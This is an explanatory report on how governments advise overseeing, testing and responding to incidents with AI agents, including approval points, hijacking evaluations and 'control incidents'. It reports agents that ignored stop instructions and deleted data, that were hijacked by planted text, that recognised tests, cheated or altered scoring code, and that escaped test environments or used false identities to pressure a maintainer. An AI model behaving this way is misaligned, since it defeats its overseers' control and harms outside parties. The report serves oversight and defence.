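- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data for good, sending messages or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- anything the user wants to be asked about, such as purchases above a certain sum

It recommends that the harness, rather than the prompt, enforce approval wherever possible, as with other critical safeguards. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an agent that began deleting messages from a safety researcher's inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting.

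### Approving, supervising and reviewing

A person can approve an action before it happens, watch the agent as it works and stop it if necessary, or review its actions afterwards. The Five Eyes agencies recommend all three but don't say when each is enough.

At the pump maker, approval means that a payment waits until a clerk in accounts agrees to it. Under supervision, the clerk watches on a screen as the agent pays, and the money goes out unless she stops it. In a later review, she reads the log on Friday and tries to recover whatever the agent shouldn't have paid. Only approval protects the firm if she does nothing, but it is also the slowest because every payment has to wait for her.

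The software company Dayos, another of IMDA's examples, uses risk to decide how much human oversight its agent for internal IT requests needs. The company scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review at each step was realistic. The agent handles password resets and other easily reversed jobs, which make up 60% of requests, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. For another 30%, such as diagnosing failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must sign off. The agent does not act on the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

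Software workers use a mix of oversight methods. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of those surveyed, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents during a task when necessary, and 52.3% said they check the result afterwards.

### Four premises behind approval points

The case for approval points rests on four premises:

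1. People can identify potentially harmful actions in advance.
2. The reviewer understands what the agent is proposing.
3. The reviewer pays attention.
4. There is time to intervene.

If all four hold, a harmful action reaches a person who recognises and refuses it. Otherwise, the action may go ahead, with a human named as responsible for it.

**Identifying the harm.** A rule can easily pick out a deletion or a large payment, but it is much harder to write one for harm that depends on context. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action itself may not contain the information needed to judge it. For example, each of the dishonest supplier's ten invoices for $3,900 looks like any other small bill.

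Software can select actions for human review quite well when the harm is visible in a single action. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. For one group, a language model decided beforehand which actions to refer to a person. It referred all seven, along with three that the task required. Seven scripted actions are a small test, but the weak point was the human review, in which participants approved 46.1% of the out-of-task actions.

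Many approval prompts show a command without explaining what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files and found that uninformative approval prompts contributed to the trouble in 31 of them. One prompt asked for permission to run a file called setup.py, a routine-looking request that, if approved, would let any code in the file run.

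IMDA recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear. In its example, Tencent's coding assistant explains complex commands in plain language, saying for instance that a command will back up a database and leave the original unchanged. The explanation helps only if it is true. It is written in the first person, as if by the agent, so hidden text that hijacked the agent might distort both the command and the explanation. IMDA warns that a model's stated reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions.

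Even a clear and truthful request may leave out a fact the approver needs. The person in accounts who approved the payment for the pump maker's surplus valves fully understood the request, but nothing she was shown included the actual stock level.

Two problems make people less attentive when they review an agent's requests for approval. Approval fatigue comes from the number of requests: people who have clicked "allow" fifty times stop reading. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a system too much, especially one that has been reliable so far. Showing people fewer requests reduces fatigue but does little about bias. If a clerk sees eight requests a day and one in 1,000 is wrong, she will see an error about once every six months, and she is unlikely to keep checking carefully for that long.

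There is good evidence that people often don't read permission requests carefully. Only 47.7% of the practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions said they did. In the same survey, which allowed several answers, 33.6% said they skimmed requests, 20.6% said they approved them by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Because these answers are self-reported, the true figures are probably worse. Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users of Anthropic's Claude Code approve 93% of its permission prompts. That rate is weaker evidence of inattention, because people should approve nearly everything a good agent asks for.

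Yan's experiment is more informative because it measured how people responded to requests that went beyond the task. The 34 participants who had to decide on all 18 actions approved 40.3% of the out-of-task ones, although every request was in plain language. That figure includes a harmless phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of them allowed. Without the call, they approved about a third. Twelve let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, and twelve let it read their private messages. The scenario was a fictional day, so participants may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. But they had to stay alert for only a few minutes, while the pump maker's clerk has to do so every day.

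IMDA's suggestion that users set their own boundaries did not help in this experiment. A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They put off most decisions by choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved 66.8% of the out-of-task actions that the assistant asked about. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so the comparison with the other groups is not fully random.

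**Having time.** The fourth premise, that the human has time to act, is a serious problem mainly for live supervision, because at an approval point the agent waits. The PocketOS agent deleted the company's data in nine seconds, and the agent in the researcher's inbox did not stop when she told it to. The Five Eyes agencies acknowledge that agents can outpace human monitoring. Waiting can also be a problem. IMDA advises that the system should refuse an action if the human supervisor can't be reached, which is right for a payment but may be wrong for a security agent working overnight.

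### 400 actions a day

The pump maker's agent handles about 50 invoices on a working day. Suppose each invoice takes eight actions, such as looking up an order or sending an email, and a clerk spends 30 seconds reviewing each action. Reviewing all 400 actions would take her 200 minutes, while processing the invoices by hand, at six minutes each, would take 300. The agent would save her only a third of the time, and the reviewing would be much duller work.

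If a reviewer checks only the riskiest 2% of 400 actions, she sees eight and needs four minutes. The other 392 go ahead without review, so however careful she is, she can't catch a harmful action unless the system ranks it among those eight.

Eight is also fewer than the official advice implies. IMDA counts payments and outgoing messages as irreversible, and the agent makes about 50 payments a day, so approving those alone would take 25 minutes a day. IMDA also gives the example of requiring approval only for payments above a set amount. This limit would reduce the work but let the dishonest supplier's small invoices through.

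Yan also tested how well a language model can sort tools into categories such as spending and deleting from their descriptions alone. If a user had banned a category, the model would have missed 14% of the tools that belonged in it and wrongly stopped 4% of those that didn't. Sending doubtful cases to a person cut the misses to 11% but raised the needless interruptions to 7%. If the same rates applied to the pump maker's actions, the clerk would get about 16 needless requests a day without that step and 27 with it. Both are already more than the eight she had time for.

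The firm stops a harmful action only if the sorting catches it and the clerk then refuses it. If the sorting catches 86% of harmful actions and the clerk refuses 60% of those she sees, the firm stops about 52%. Perfect sorting would raise this to 60%, while a clerk who refused every harmful action she saw would raise it to 86%. The percentages come from different tests, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a firm with a decent sorting system should worry more about its reviewers.

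Sandboxing can reduce the number of approvals needed. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, lets its developers run coding agents in a sandbox, where some commands need no approval because they can't reach anything important. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut the number of prompts in Claude Code by 84%. The pump maker probably couldn't achieve the same cut, because an invoice agent has to send real emails and make real payments. If it could, it would have 64 requests a day left, which would take 32 minutes to review.

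People can also approve a plan instead of each step. At the payments company Ant International, employees describe a task in plain language, and software turns the description into a written procedure that they confirm before it becomes code. A person can read one procedure carefully, and the agent then follows it many times. But the approval covers only situations the procedure provides for, so this approach works better for invoice matching than for an assistant whose tasks change often.

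### Undoing mistakes, checking reviewers and training them

Neither framework assumes that reviewers are reliable. The Five Eyes agencies rely on reversibility, and want operators to be able to return a system to an earlier working state. If Dayos's agent resets the wrong password, an engineer can reset it again, so a tired reviewer's mistake does little damage. This only works if somebody notices the mistake in time, and it can't recover a payment that a thief has already withdrawn or conceal prices that a competitor has already read.

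IMDA wants organisations to check the human reviewers as well. When MDDI launched the framework in January, its summary of human accountability mentioned only approval checkpoints. The May version adds two measurements, the override rate (how often people reject or change what an agent proposes) and how long they take to respond. A very low override rate or very short response times may show that someone is approving without reading. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

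These measurements are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If 1% of requests are bad, even a perfect reviewer rejects only ten in 1,000, so an override rate near zero could mean that the reviewer is careless or that the agent has improved. Speed is also ambiguous. The people in Yan's experiment who decided on every action took about eight seconds per action, which is enough time to check a simple request but not to compare an invoice with an order. The firm could learn more by planting 20 bad requests among the real ones, set up so that approving them does no harm, and counting how many the clerk refuses. Airports test their baggage screeners this way, but neither framework recommends it for agents.

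Training is the third remedy. IMDA wants reviewers to know how agents typically fail and to have enough expertise to judge their work. X0PA, which sells recruitment software, has people make the decisions at shortlisting and final selection, and trains recruiters to expect its agents to misread unusual careers. A recruiter who knows this may look again at a nurse who spent five years running a farm, but a low score from the agent makes the recruiter less likely to notice that application.

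Training addresses people's understanding more than their attention. Salerno and colleagues surveyed professionals, most with over five years in IT, and a third still said they had grown less careful. IMDA advises that people write a justification before deciding on a high-risk action. This is more promising than training because it is difficult to justify a decision without reading the request. It is quite practical if a person has eight actions to review, but would be too burdensome with 400.

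Expertise also fades without practice. IMDA warns that agents are taking over the entry-level tasks that new staff learn from, and asks organisations to identify each job's core skills and give people enough real work to maintain those skills. At the pump maker, clerks might still process some invoices entirely by hand. The firm would lose a little of the time the agent saves, but its reviewers would still be able to recognise a wrong invoice.

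## Testing agents before and after release

Human reviewers see only a small share of an agent's actions, so most of those actions have to be safe without review. Governments therefore want organisations to test agents before relying on them and to keep testing and monitoring them afterwards.

### What to test, and who should do it

IMDA wants organisations to check that an agent completes its task accurately, follows company policy, handles errors and unusual cases, and calls the right tools in the right order, with the right permissions and inputs. At the pump maker, a tester might submit an invoice for an order that doesn't exist, disconnect the delivery records halfway through a task, or send a $4,200 invoice to see whether the payment waits for approval.

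The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners focus more on attacks. They recommend red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and chaos testing, in which testers break part of a system to see how the rest responds.

Both documents also call for testing several agents together. In the surplus valves case, testing the ordering agent and the invoice agent separately would have revealed no fault, since each correctly handled the figures it received. To expose the problem, a tester would have to feed a false stock figure into the whole chain and see whether anything stopped it.

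The documents assign this work to different people. The Five Eyes agencies direct most of their advice on pre-release testing to developers and vendors. They expect vendors and operators to keep evaluating agents during and after rollout, and to check regularly whether an agent can get around its safeguards. IMDA writes for the company that deploys the agent, and assigns testing and monitoring to that company's product team and red teaming to its security team.

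If the pump maker bought its agent, it would need both kinds of testing. The vendor can attack the agent far more thoroughly than the pump maker could, but it can't test the agent on the pump maker's own supplier register and approval rules. Vendors test their agents within their own products, but perhaps not on actions that cross from one product to another. If a firm can't test those actions either, it can forbid them. The drug company MSD, one of IMDA's examples, confines each vendor's agent to that vendor's product by default because of this gap in testing.

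### Why an agent is harder to test than a chatbot

To test a chatbot, a firm can collect typical questions and judge the answers. But an agent's final result can be correct even when it made a mistake in an earlier step. Suppose the invoice agent pays the right sum without looking up the delivery. The firm loses nothing this time, but it will overpay the next time a delivery is short. IMDA therefore wants tests to cover the entire workflow, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls.

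Ordinary code can check whether the agent looked up the delivery before it requested the payment, but a person or another language model has to judge the agent's reasoning. IMDA notes that workflows can be too long and unstructured for people or simple scripts to process, so companies increasingly use models to evaluate agents, with some human review.

Small error rates also add up over a sequence of actions. If an agent gets each of the eight actions on an invoice right 99% of the time, it gets all eight right only about 92% of the time, assuming that errors are independent and nothing corrects them. An agent advertised as 99% accurate per step may therefore mishandle about one invoice in thirteen.

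An agent can act differently when it repeats the same task, so one successful run shows only that it can succeed. IMDA recommends running each test several times, with small changes to the input and across varied data. The Five Eyes agencies also want evaluators to vary the agent's autonomy, its tools, the presence of other agents and the timing of the test. They suggest Best-of-N sampling, which means taking several responses to the same prompt and selecting the best. This helps evaluators find the limit of what an agent can do, which matters if they are worried about a dangerous ability, whereas the pump maker has more reason to look at the worst response.

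The test environment has to resemble real use without letting the agent do real damage. Google and three Singaporean agencies tried this with agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one project, an agent tested the safety of other companies' chatbots. The chatbots were real, but the team kept some of them in a staging environment. The agent relied on screenshots and had trouble copying long answers accurately. When the team set up a malicious chatbot, the agent sometimes followed its instructions to visit arbitrary web addresses. In another project, an agent that helped citizens apply for social assistance often included personal details that the application didn't need. Its logged reasoning sometimes included the assumption that it had to pass on everything it received.

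A second Singaporean case shows how to design a test with a clear right answer. The property company City Developments Limited wanted to know whether its internal agent would reveal data to employees who were not authorised to see it. The consultancy Knovel set up 28 combinations of seven user accounts and four business areas. Its testers logged in as a restricted user, such as a property employee, and asked increasingly indirect questions about data that user should not see, such as a hotel's revenue. They then compared the replies with those given to an authorised account, and any match revealed a leak. IMDA describes the method but gives no results.

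### What US tests of hijacking found

In January 2025, the US testing centre CAISI measured how easily attackers could hijack an agent with planted text. Its experiment, described in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, used AgentDojo, an open-source testing framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office, a travel service, a bank and the chat program Slack. In each test, the agent gets an ordinary task and encounters text written to make it do something else. The agent counts as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task.

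The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the most resistant models at the time. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. Specialists from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others. The best one succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three settings.

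Both tests used the same model, so the 11% mostly reflected how old the attacks were. A firm that saw only that figure would have thought its agent much safer than it was. A security result therefore means little without a description of the attacks, and it becomes less useful as attackers invent new ones.

CAISI also tried attacks with five different aims 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attack had had a 57% chance each time, almost all would have succeeded within 25 attempts, so some must have failed nearly every time. CAISI recommends reporting results for each aim separately, both for this reason and because some aims are more harmful than others. One aim was to send a harmless email. Another was to steal the user's largest files, delete them and demand a ransom, which succeeded less often but would be far worse.

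Those results are dated, since the model is two years old. CAISI's newer *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers 13 leading models. In a public contest hosted by the security company Gray Swan, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents and succeeded at least once against every model.

That is about 19,000 attempts per model, so "at least once" could describe a very resistant model or a very weak one. The differences between models are more useful to a buyer. CAISI reports that the differences were sharp and did not consistently match capability, so a firm can't assume that the most capable model is the hardest to hijack. Attacks that beat the more resistant models were also likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A firm with little time for testing could therefore start with attacks that have beaten the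 most resistant models.

According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the paper on the contest, each developer receives the attack data for its own models, and AISI and CAISI receive the full set. A developer can train its next model against those attacks. This should make the model safer, but it also makes the same attacks a weaker test of it.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, describes an earlier month-long challenge covering 22 models. Participants made 1.8 million attacks and got agents to break their policies over 60,000 times, about once in 30 attempts. The participants were experts, so ordinary attackers might succeed less often.

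CAISI has also found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek are easier to hijack than leading US models. Its parent agency, NIST, openly promotes American leadership in AI, so it would be worth having another country's institute repeat the comparison.

### Joint exercises and tests of unreleased models

In July 2025, government testing bodies published the results of a joint exercise in testing agents. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* and the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). It was the network's third exercise and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members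 that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

The stated aim was to develop better, shared ways of testing agents. Operators would get more immediate use from a ranking of products, but rankings from different countries are hard to compare until the testers agree on a method. For example, if one institute gives an agent one attempt at each task and another gives it ten, their success rates measure different things.

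Some governments also test models before the public can use them. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow tests before and after release. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so CAISI can assess capabilities that might threaten national security.

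Such a test shows little about how the pump maker's agent will handle invoices, which depends just as much on the firm's tools, permissions and instructions. Other US projects are also mainly about models or the people who use them. NIST's new AI Technology Evaluation will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Exclusive data should make it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers. In late November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", or how much better people do at a task when AI helps them. An ordinary operator still has to do most of its agent's testing itself.

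### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose the pump maker tests its agent on 300 invoices and finds no wrong payments. It can then be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, using the rule of thumb of three divided by the number of trials. The rule works because an agent that failed 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of getting all 300 invoices right, and an agent that failed more often would have an even smaller chance.

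A failure rate of 1% may still be far too high. An operator that runs its agent 10,000 times a day could have up to 100 failures a day, even if the agent never failed in testing. The table shows how many test runs without a failure it takes to support a claim of a lower rate.

| Clean test runs | Failure rate is probably below | Possible failures at 50 runs a day | Possible failures at 10,000 runs a day |
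|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | One every 2 days | 100 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | One every 20 days | 10 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | One every 200 days | 1 a day |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. But the pump maker handles 1,000 invoices a month, so 30,000 runs would use up two and a half years of invoices. If even one of the 300 payments is wrong, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

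The calculation assumes that the test invoices are independent of one another. If the firm runs 30 different invoices ten times each, it learns a lot about how the agent handles those 30 but much less about how it will handle the next supplier's unusual layout. The calculation also doesn't cover attackers, who did far better with new attacks than with known ones in CAISI's experiment.

A clean test also applies only to the version the firm tested. IMDA lists model updates and changes to tools among the events that should trigger a review. If the vendor replaces the model after the test, the 300 clean runs describe an agent the firm no longer uses. The firm could keep the 300 invoices and run them again after each update, which would reveal a large drop in reliability but not a small one.

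### Agents that recognise a test, or cheat on it

A test is also misleading if the agent behaves differently when nobody is testing it. The Five Eyes agencies list this among their behaviour risks, and suggest that agents may adapt their behaviour to the situation because designers optimise them to do well on key tests. A model that has seen thousands of tests in training may behave more carefully whenever its input looks like a test, without any intention to deceive.

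Running more tests doesn't solve this problem. If the invoice agent refers every doubtful bill to a clerk during tests but pays some of them in real use, 30,000 test runs without a failure are as misleading as 300.

It is unclear how often agents behave differently in tests than in real use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report, cites cases in which models detected that they were being evaluated, but concludes only that this raises a suspicion of different behaviour in real use. A model can recognise a test without acting differently because of it, so a cautious operator should plan for agents that do act differently without assuming that all of them will.

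One way to check whether a model recognises that it is being tested is to read the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The think tank IAPS wants policymakers to keep this possible. Its *Evaluation Awareness* says that much of what researchers know about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, comes from reading such text. It also says that independent evaluators, including CAISI, lack the time and access they need for rigorous tests. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, urged NIST to support work on test recognition in agents.

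However, a model's written reasoning does not reliably reveal cheating. CyberScoop reported in 2026 that AISI had tested OpenAI and Anthropic models for cheating in cyber evaluations and found that every one attempted it. The models often left no trace of this in their written reasoning and did not reliably admit it when asked. AISI concluded that detecting cheating will probably require robust monitoring.

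Cheating on a test is a form of specification gaming. NIST explains that agents have more opportunities for this than chatbots do, because an agent that can write and run code, or reach the internet, can solve a task in many ways the evaluator never thought of. METR, a research group that evaluates models, has seen models change the tests or the scoring code to raise their scores. CAISI responded by building a tool that searches the records of its past evaluations for signs of cheating. This is more reliable than asking the agent whether it cheated, because the records show what it did.

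As simple precautions, the pump maker can store the correct answers and the scoring program where the agent has no access, and test it on real invoices from last year instead of obviously invented ones. It can also compare test results with real use. If the agent referred 30 of 1,000 test invoices to a clerk but refers only ten of 1,000 real ones, the firm should find out why. The real invoices may be easier, so a clerk would need to process some of them separately before the firm concludes that the agent recognized the tests and behaved differently in them.

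### Tests that reach real systems

Tests that are harder for agents to recognise are usually more realistic, which can make them more dangerous. The OpenAI models that entered Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were being tested at the time. Two months earlier, IMDA had warned organisations to weigh realism against the risk of giving agents early access to tools that affect the real world.

The danger of a test depends heavily on the ability being tested. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so the models might find and use any flaw in the test environment. An invoice agent has a much narrower task, and a firm can test it with real documents and a fake bank. The fake payment tool accepts each request in the same format as the real one and records it, but sends no money. The firm should also block the test computer from connecting to the real bank, in case a forgotten credential would give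 the agent access.

This makes the data realistic without connecting the agent to anything valuable. It works less well for an agent that browses the open web, because nobody can build a convincing copy of it. For these agents, the Singaporean projects with Google kept people involved during testing to catch unexpected behaviour. A firm could also let the agent read real websites but prevent it from submitting forms or logging in, though the firm would then learn nothing about how the agent does those two things.

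### No pass mark

Neither the Singapore framework nor the Five Eyes guidance specifies how well an agent must perform before an organisation may use it. IMDA lets each organisation decide what risk it can tolerate, and the Five Eyes agencies give no figures for when an agent should get more access. A firm could follow either document and still deploy an agent that paid one invoice in 20 wrongly in testing.

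One reason for leaving out a number is that the same failure rate can be harmless when an agent sorts newsletters and disastrous when it makes payments. There is also no agreed test to set a pass mark for. The Five Eyes agencies say that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate agents' security. In January, NIST was still asking the public how to measure agent security.

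But without a pass mark, the people who want to deploy an agent also decide what counts as good enough, possibly after seeing the results. Buyers can't compare vendors either, because "tested" may mean ten runs or 10,000. Governments could reduce both problems without setting a universal pass mark, by asking each organisation to write down its own before testing and to publish, or at least record, the number of runs, the types of attack and the version of the model.

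The pump maker might decide it can tolerate one wrong payment every three months. It handles 3,000 invoices in that time, so it needs a failure rate below one in 3,000. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 9,000 test runs without a failure, which few firms of its size would do. It could instead accept a weaker test result and limit the cost of each failure, for example by capping payments and requiring approval for new suppliers. The number of tests a firm needs therefore depends partly on how tightly it restricts the agent.

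MDDI announced in January that IMDA was developing separate guidelines for testing agents, which may give more detailed advice. The May version of the framework still refers readers to an earlier starter kit for testing applications built on language models.

### Monitoring after release

IMDA recommends a gradual rollout, beginning with experienced users, well-secured tools or lower-risk systems. Singapore's GovTech began doing this with coding agents in October 2025. At first it gave them only to its own employees, kept them away from critical systems and did not let them connect to outside tools. It used this period to set up central logging and test its safeguards with mock attacks. In the second phase, it is extending the agents to developers in other government agencies and later to outside contractors. A gradual rollout limits the number of people affected by a failure that the tests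 missed, but it may delay the discovery of rare failures because fewer people are using the agent.

Once an agent is in use, IMDA wants automatic alerts for events such as attempts at unauthorised access or an unusual number of repeated tool calls. It advises organisations to decide beforehand how to respond to each type of alert. Minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while serious ones should stop the agent until a person has looked at them. The Five Eyes agencies add that monitoring should cover the agent's internal steps as well as its output, and should flag differences between an agent's stated plans and its actions. They also want several independent monitoring systems to check one another.

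Alerts can overwhelm staff. If an alarm wrongly goes off in 1% of 10,000 daily runs, staff get about 100 false alarms a day and may soon treat them as carelessly as they treat approval requests. Concentrating on high-risk actions, such as payments and database changes, as IMDA advises, makes the number more manageable.

NIST's March 2026 report is about monitoring after release, for AI systems in general. Rao and colleagues, who wrote it, drew on 87 papers and three 2025 workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They argue that tests before release can't reproduce the variety of real use, and they divide monitoring into six categories. The examples in the table apply these categories to the pump maker.

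| Category | What NIST wants to know | Example at the pump maker |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | More wrong payments after a model update |
| Operations | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | The agent loses contact with the delivery records every Monday |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Clerks can't tell why the agent held an invoice |
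| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Repeated requests to pay an unknown account |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | The agent stores personal data that it should delete |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Hardly measurable at one firm |

The categories are a useful reminder that a firm can watch for hackers and miss a slow decline in accuracy, but the report doesn't explain how to do the monitoring. Its main contribution is a list of unsolved problems, including how to detect gradual changes in performance, combine logs from many different systems, and identify deceptive behaviour. Workshop participants repeatedly asked for further guidance. The list fairly reflects what they found difficult, but it doesn't show how common each problem is among companies that use agents.

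Rao and colleagues also leave open how often to monitor and how much of the work to automate. A simple example suggests why both matter. Suppose an operator has 10,000 runs a day, 1% of them go wrong, and a reviewer checks 50 at random each day. She would need six days to check the 300 runs that give her a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and by then there would have been about 600 failures. If she checked 300 runs on the first day, she would have the same chance after about 100 failures.

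## When an agent acts without instruction

When monitoring shows that an agent has done something nobody asked for, its operator has to stop it, find out what happened and tell anyone it affected. The Key Practices, which NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026, describe how developers of highly capable agents should do this. They call such an event a "control incident".

### What happened in 2026

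The Key Practices followed a summer in which several AI companies disclosed that their models had left test environments, as The Vanguard USA notes. In the best-known case, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

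Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. It found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of outside organisations, according to The Space Lab's *Trump’s White House Is Testing OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google* (2026). Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* instead reports six incidents in 141,006 evaluations at an unnamed laboratory, presumably Anthropic. Lebanon24 was summarising, in Arabic, an article sponsored by BeyondTrust, which sells identity security. The rate is about one in 47,000 runs by the first count and one in 23,500 by the second.

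The British testing body AISI found a far higher rate in its tests in July. Agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no harm from any of the runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off some safeguards, so the figure doesn't measure how often products on sale fail, but it does show how much the rate depends on test conditions.

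In Australia, an agent got into a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Ariel Parnes, the security executive writing in TechRadar, says notification took 84 days in that case, 72 days in a Philadelphia case and about four months in one involving Google. These are his own figures, and his company, Mitiga, sells security services. If the figures are even roughly right, the delays are a serious problem for victims, because an organisation that deletes its access logs after 60 days would have had no logs left to examine from the time of the incident in any of the three cases.

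### Definitions

US law defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. The definition, reprinted in the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), also covers events that break the law or an organisation's security policies, or are about to. These incidents target a system or its information, whereas a control incident comes from the AI system itself, as the National Law Review explains.

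The Key Practices define a control incident as one or more agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed these limits to define the intended scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. A control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident, although one was imminent or reasonably foreseeable.

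The definition doesn't require harm. The agent that pressed the open-source maintainer achieved nothing, but it contacted an outsider under a false identity, though no operator had asked it to. This is probably a control incident rather than a near-miss, because the agent had already crossed a limit by the time the maintainer refused.

The limit can also be implicit, so operators don't have to foresee and write down every forbidden action. In the Melbourne case, Andrew never told his agent to leave other people's gym bookings alone, but any human assistant would have understood that. But people can disagree afterwards about what was implied. They can also disagree about what counts as "significant", since the definition sets no threshold.

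The new category overlaps with the old one. An agent that breaks into another company's systems causes a control incident at its developer and a cybersecurity incident at the victim. Even within the developer, an agent's violation of a security policy might well have met the older definition. The new category is most useful for events that a security team might not consider its responsibility. The agencies' examples include agents that move machinery in unauthorised ways, contact outsiders, or make payments without authority.

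Near-misses are valuable because they are more common than incidents and can be learned from with less harm. EU cybersecurity law already recognises them for ordinary computer systems. Deciding which events to record is difficult. Coding agents requested about 1.28 million commands in four weeks, according to BeyondTrust research cited by Lebanon24. If the controls had refused one command in 1,000, they would have refused about 1,280, or 46 a day. Most would have been harmless mistakes, such as a request for a file the agent had no permission to open, and someone would have had to pick out the few that came close to an incident.

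### Three cases at the pump maker and PocketOS

Suppose hidden text on an invoice gets the pump maker's agent to pay a thief. An adversary directed the payment, so under the Key Practices it was an instructed action and a cybersecurity incident, even though the agent appears to be out of control. The agencies treat prompt injection and deliberately tampered models this way because the agent did not depart from its task on its own.

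The BeyondTrust article objects that investigators can rarely apply this distinction when an incident begins. At that point they know which identity the agent used, what permissions it had and what it did, but not why it acted, according to Lebanon24. The objection is fair, but it matters less in the first hour than later, because the pump maker should stop the agent, revoke its credentials and save the logs whether the cause was hidden text, a stolen credential or the agent's own error. It can classify the incident after someone has read the invoice.

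A case without a thief is harder to classify. Suppose an honest supplier writes "please use our new account from June", and the agent changes the bank details in the register, which only the accounts office is allowed to do. The supplier is neither the operator nor an adversary, so the change was uninstructed and is arguably a control incident. If a fraudster had sent the same sentence, the change would not have been a control incident. The classification therefore depends on the motives of someone outside the firm, which the logs don't record.

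In another case, a technician accidentally leaves the supplier register open to changes. The agent finds that a supplier is missing, adds it and pays its invoice. The firm never meant the agent to add suppliers, and nobody told it to. This is still a control incident despite the technician's mistake, because the agencies' examples of such incidents include exploiting a weakness caused by human error. If the firm recorded only a "configuration error", it would correct the permission but might never investigate why the agent exploited the mistake or whether it would do the same elsewhere.

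Harm that an agent causes within its permissions may or may not be a control incident. Eurasia Review's article distinguishes permission to use a tool from authority for a particular task. A purchasing agent, for example, may be allowed to compare offers but not to place an order. According to IT Brew, PocketOS's founder claimed that his coding agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. But the agent's task was in the staging environment, so its authority hardly extended to the live customer database. The deletion was probably a control incident, even though no technical control prevented it.

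The pump maker's surplus valves, by contrast, resulted from an ordinary malfunction. The ordering agent did its assigned task using a false stock figure and crossed no limit, so this was not a control incident, though the firm may have lost more money than in the register case. An operator that looked only for control incidents would miss such malfunctions, which are likely to be more common in office work.

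### The ten practices

The practices cover five stages of an incident. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. According to ExecutiveGov, the agencies based the practices on NIST's incident response guide, its general cybersecurity framework and its centre CAISSI's experience testing advanced models.

| Stage | Practice | What the agencies expect |
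|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Agents get only the access they need, and the developer can stop them quickly |
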